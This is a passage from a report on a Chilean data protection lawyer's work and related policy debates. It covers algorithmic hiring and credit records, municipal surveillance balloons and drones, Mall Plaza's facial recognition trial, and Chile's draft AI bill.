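Viollier came to AI through data protection law. His earliest known signed work on algorithms is the 2021 Leiden thesis. He followed it with the 2023 talk on the right to an explanation and the 2025 article on web scraping, which developers use to collect training data. He has no known signed text on facial recognition and no known public statement on Chile's AI bill. He may have given interviews or testimony on either, since that was an ordinary part of the work at Derechos Digitales, but other people signed the detailed texts on Chilean facial recognition.

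### Credit records, hiring and automated decisions

Derechos Digitales was already worried about automated decisions a year before Viollier's first signed report. In a January 2016 study, it asked whether Chilean law could cope with employers who use large databases and algorithms to choose staff (Derechos Digitales, 2016). Viollier and Patricio Velasco may have written the study, but it names no authors and their authorship is unconfirmed, so this report attributes its arguments to the organisation.

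The study starts with DICOM, the popular name for a credit bureau that the American company Equifax took over fully in 1997. It sold reports on people's debts, which employers bought to screen applicants. People in debt therefore could not get the work they needed to pay their debts. The sponsors of the 2012 law against this practice estimated that it affected about 1.2 million people. The law still left a gap, because in 2013 the Labour Directorate decided that employers could ask for credit records for some posts, and the study gives a cashier as an example.

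The researchers interviewed ten people, including lawyers, a headhunter, software companies and civic groups. None knew of a Chilean employer that used big data tools to choose staff, and the headhunter compared the job to a craftsman's. The Labour Directorate and the national statistics institute had no figures. The study is therefore about a harm the researchers expected, and most of their evidence for it comes from the United States.

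In its closest Chilean case, which involved no algorithm, a worker sued his employer for unfair dismissal and won, but then could not find another job in his industry. Some companies told him the lawsuit was the reason, and he later discovered that anyone could look it up on the judiciary's website. He told the researchers he regretted suing.

Automation could make such discrimination harder to detect. A program that is not given an applicant's race can still use many other facts that correlate with it, and the company can refuse to explain the program by calling it a trade secret. Rejected applicants also had little recourse, because the special court procedure for workers' fundamental rights did not cover people who had not yet been hired. The study recommended official statistics, a data protection authority with real powers, and rules requiring companies to disclose how they process personal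 data. It also took up two American scholars' idea that a company could keep its algorithm secret but reveal the criteria behind its decisions.

Viollier's signed 2017 report covers some of the same topics as the study, including discrimination based on online court records and the website that published names with identity numbers. According to the study, the Supreme Court sided with the website in 2015 because the data came from public sources. The overlap shows that Viollier knew the material, but it is not good evidence that he wrote the study.

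The right to an explanation, the subject of his 2023 talk with Pablo Contreras, deals with the same problem. When a program rejects an applicant, she needs to know what it counted against her, such as the length of her commute, so that she can dispute the decision, and the program's source code is little help with that. There is no record of how far Viollier thought companies should have to go, or whether he would have accepted the study's compromise on trade secrets.

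### Balloons and drones

Viollier's only documented link to camera surveillance is an acknowledgement in *Orwellian nightmares and drone policing in Chilean municipalities* (Contreras, 2021), which thanks him for information on surveillance but doesn't specify what it was. The article also cites his 2017 report on the lack of an independent agency to enforce data protection. Contreras is presumably the same Pablo Contreras who shared the platform with him two years later.

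Contreras thinks surveillance spread in Chile because it was cheap and no statute regulated it. A municipality could buy a drone for under 1,500 dollars. In 2017 the mayor of Las Condes, a rich district of Santiago, advertised one with a camera and a loudspeaker for addressing pedestrians. Municipalities wrote their own protocols, which covered operations and crime but not safeguards for the people filmed. The national government then planned 1,000 street cameras, and told Contreras that the system would be capable of facial recognition in the future.

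Las Condes and neighbouring Lo Barnechea began flying surveillance balloons in August 2015, and Derechos Digitales sued. In March 2016 the Santiago Court of Appeals unanimously ordered both municipalities to stop because the balloons violated privacy and the sanctity of the home, according to Derechos Digitales' *Court of Appeals of Santiago bans the use of surveillance balloons*. On 2 June the Supreme Court, also unanimously, allowed the balloons to fly again with limits on how they operated, according to *Corte Suprema revoca fallos y autoriza globos de vigilancia* (2016).

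Contreras objects that the judges accepted broad restrictions on rights without a law authorising them. Viollier made the same kind of objection to police hacking and the metadata decree, so he would probably agree, but he is not known to have written about the balloons or the drones.

### Facial recognition at Mall Plaza

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into measurements and reports a match if they are similar enough to stored ones. In late 2018 the shopping centre chain Mall Plaza began using such a system for security in one of its malls.

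The first objection was that the mall could not legally run the system. Derechos Digitales (2018) made it in a December 2018 statement on human rights in Chile. In a report for the organisation on facial recognition in Latin America, Vladimir Garay (2019) explained why. Measurements of a face are sensitive data, so the mall needed either a statute authorising the system or each shopper's written consent. No statute did so, and a sign at the entrance would not have counted as consent.

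The second objection was that the system did not work. The Policía de Investigaciones, Chile's detective police, tested it and reported in December 2018 that 90% of its recognitions were wrong. The other 10%, Contreras notes, were mall employees whose faces were already in the database, so on those figures the system had found no suspects.

The 90% is a share of the matches, not of the shoppers, and even fairly accurate software can produce a figure like that. Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras in a day and two of them are wanted. If the software recognises both but also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 innocent people, it will raise about 22 alerts, and about 20 of them will be wrong. The police finding, as Contreras quotes it, does not include the number of matches, so it is hard to tell whether the software was bad or was looking for very few people in a large crowd.

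Garay illustrates how serious such a mistake can be with the case of Guillermo Ibarrola. Buenos Aires police arrested him in 2019 and held him for six days because a facial recognition system had matched him to a robbery in Bahía Blanca, a city he had never visited. London's police had a 96% rate of false positives in trials between 2016 and 2018. Software has improved since then, so that rate is a poor guide to the systems a mall could buy today. But the legal objection does not depend on accuracy, and Garay argues that a system that never failed would be worse in one respect, because it could follow everyone everywhere.

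In September 2019, less than a year after the police report, Mall Plaza announced that it would extend facial recognition to other malls. It is unclear whether it did so, or whether any court or authority ever ruled on the system.

The other Chilean system that Garay describes, in the Valparaíso metro, used facial recognition to check that students and older people were not lending out their reduced-fare cards. Nobody had published how much money the metro was losing this way or what the cameras cost. Without those numbers, it is difficult to argue that scanning passengers' faces was necessary. Necessity is one part of the proportionality test that Canales and Viollier applied to metadata, but Viollier is not known to have applied the test to the metro system.

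### The AI bill

Chile has had two general AI bills. The first, from April 2023, would have set up a national AI commission and a procedure for authorising systems, according to the OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026). The second is the government's bill of 7 May 2024. Congress has since merged them, as Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara note in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a critique of the bill's design.

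The government's text defines AI broadly. In the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), it is a set of machine-based systems that infer an output, such as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, from the information they receive. A program that scores job applicants fits this definition, and so does one that matches faces. The bill then sorts uses of AI into four levels:

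- unacceptable risk, which it bans;
- high risk, which it allows under strict conditions;
- limited risk, which mainly requires openness with users;
- no evident risk, which brings no special duties.

Data protection lawyers work on AI policy in Chile partly because the bill makes the Personal Data Protection Agency its enforcer, and partly because many of the systems people worry about run on personal data. A company that screens applicants by algorithm would therefore answer to the same agency under both laws. Viollier's background suits this work well, but his 2023 talk was about the data protection reform and came six months before the government's AI bill.

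The bill had not become law when the most recent comparison, Gutiérrez and Hurtado's *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026), appeared, and there is no confirmation that Congress has passed it since. They contrast Chile, which started with a national strategy and ethical guidelines, with Peru, which passed a law and detailed regulations first and put off its strategy and guidelines.

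The main objection to the bill is that it could slow the use of AI in Chile. The bill follows the European Union's AI Act, and Gutierrez (2025), in *Proyecto de Ley sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, a note for the law firm Munita & Olavarría, asks whether that standard is realistic for Chile. The answer probably depends on how many systems are classified as high-risk. The law would have little effect on a shop that uses a spam filter, but a clinic buying a foreign diagnostic program might need documents that only the developer can supply, and might give up on the purchase.

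The Mall Plaza case suggests a different weakness, since strict rules on sensitive data did not stop the company when there was no authority to enforce them. New AI duties would have the same problem if their enforcer were not operating.
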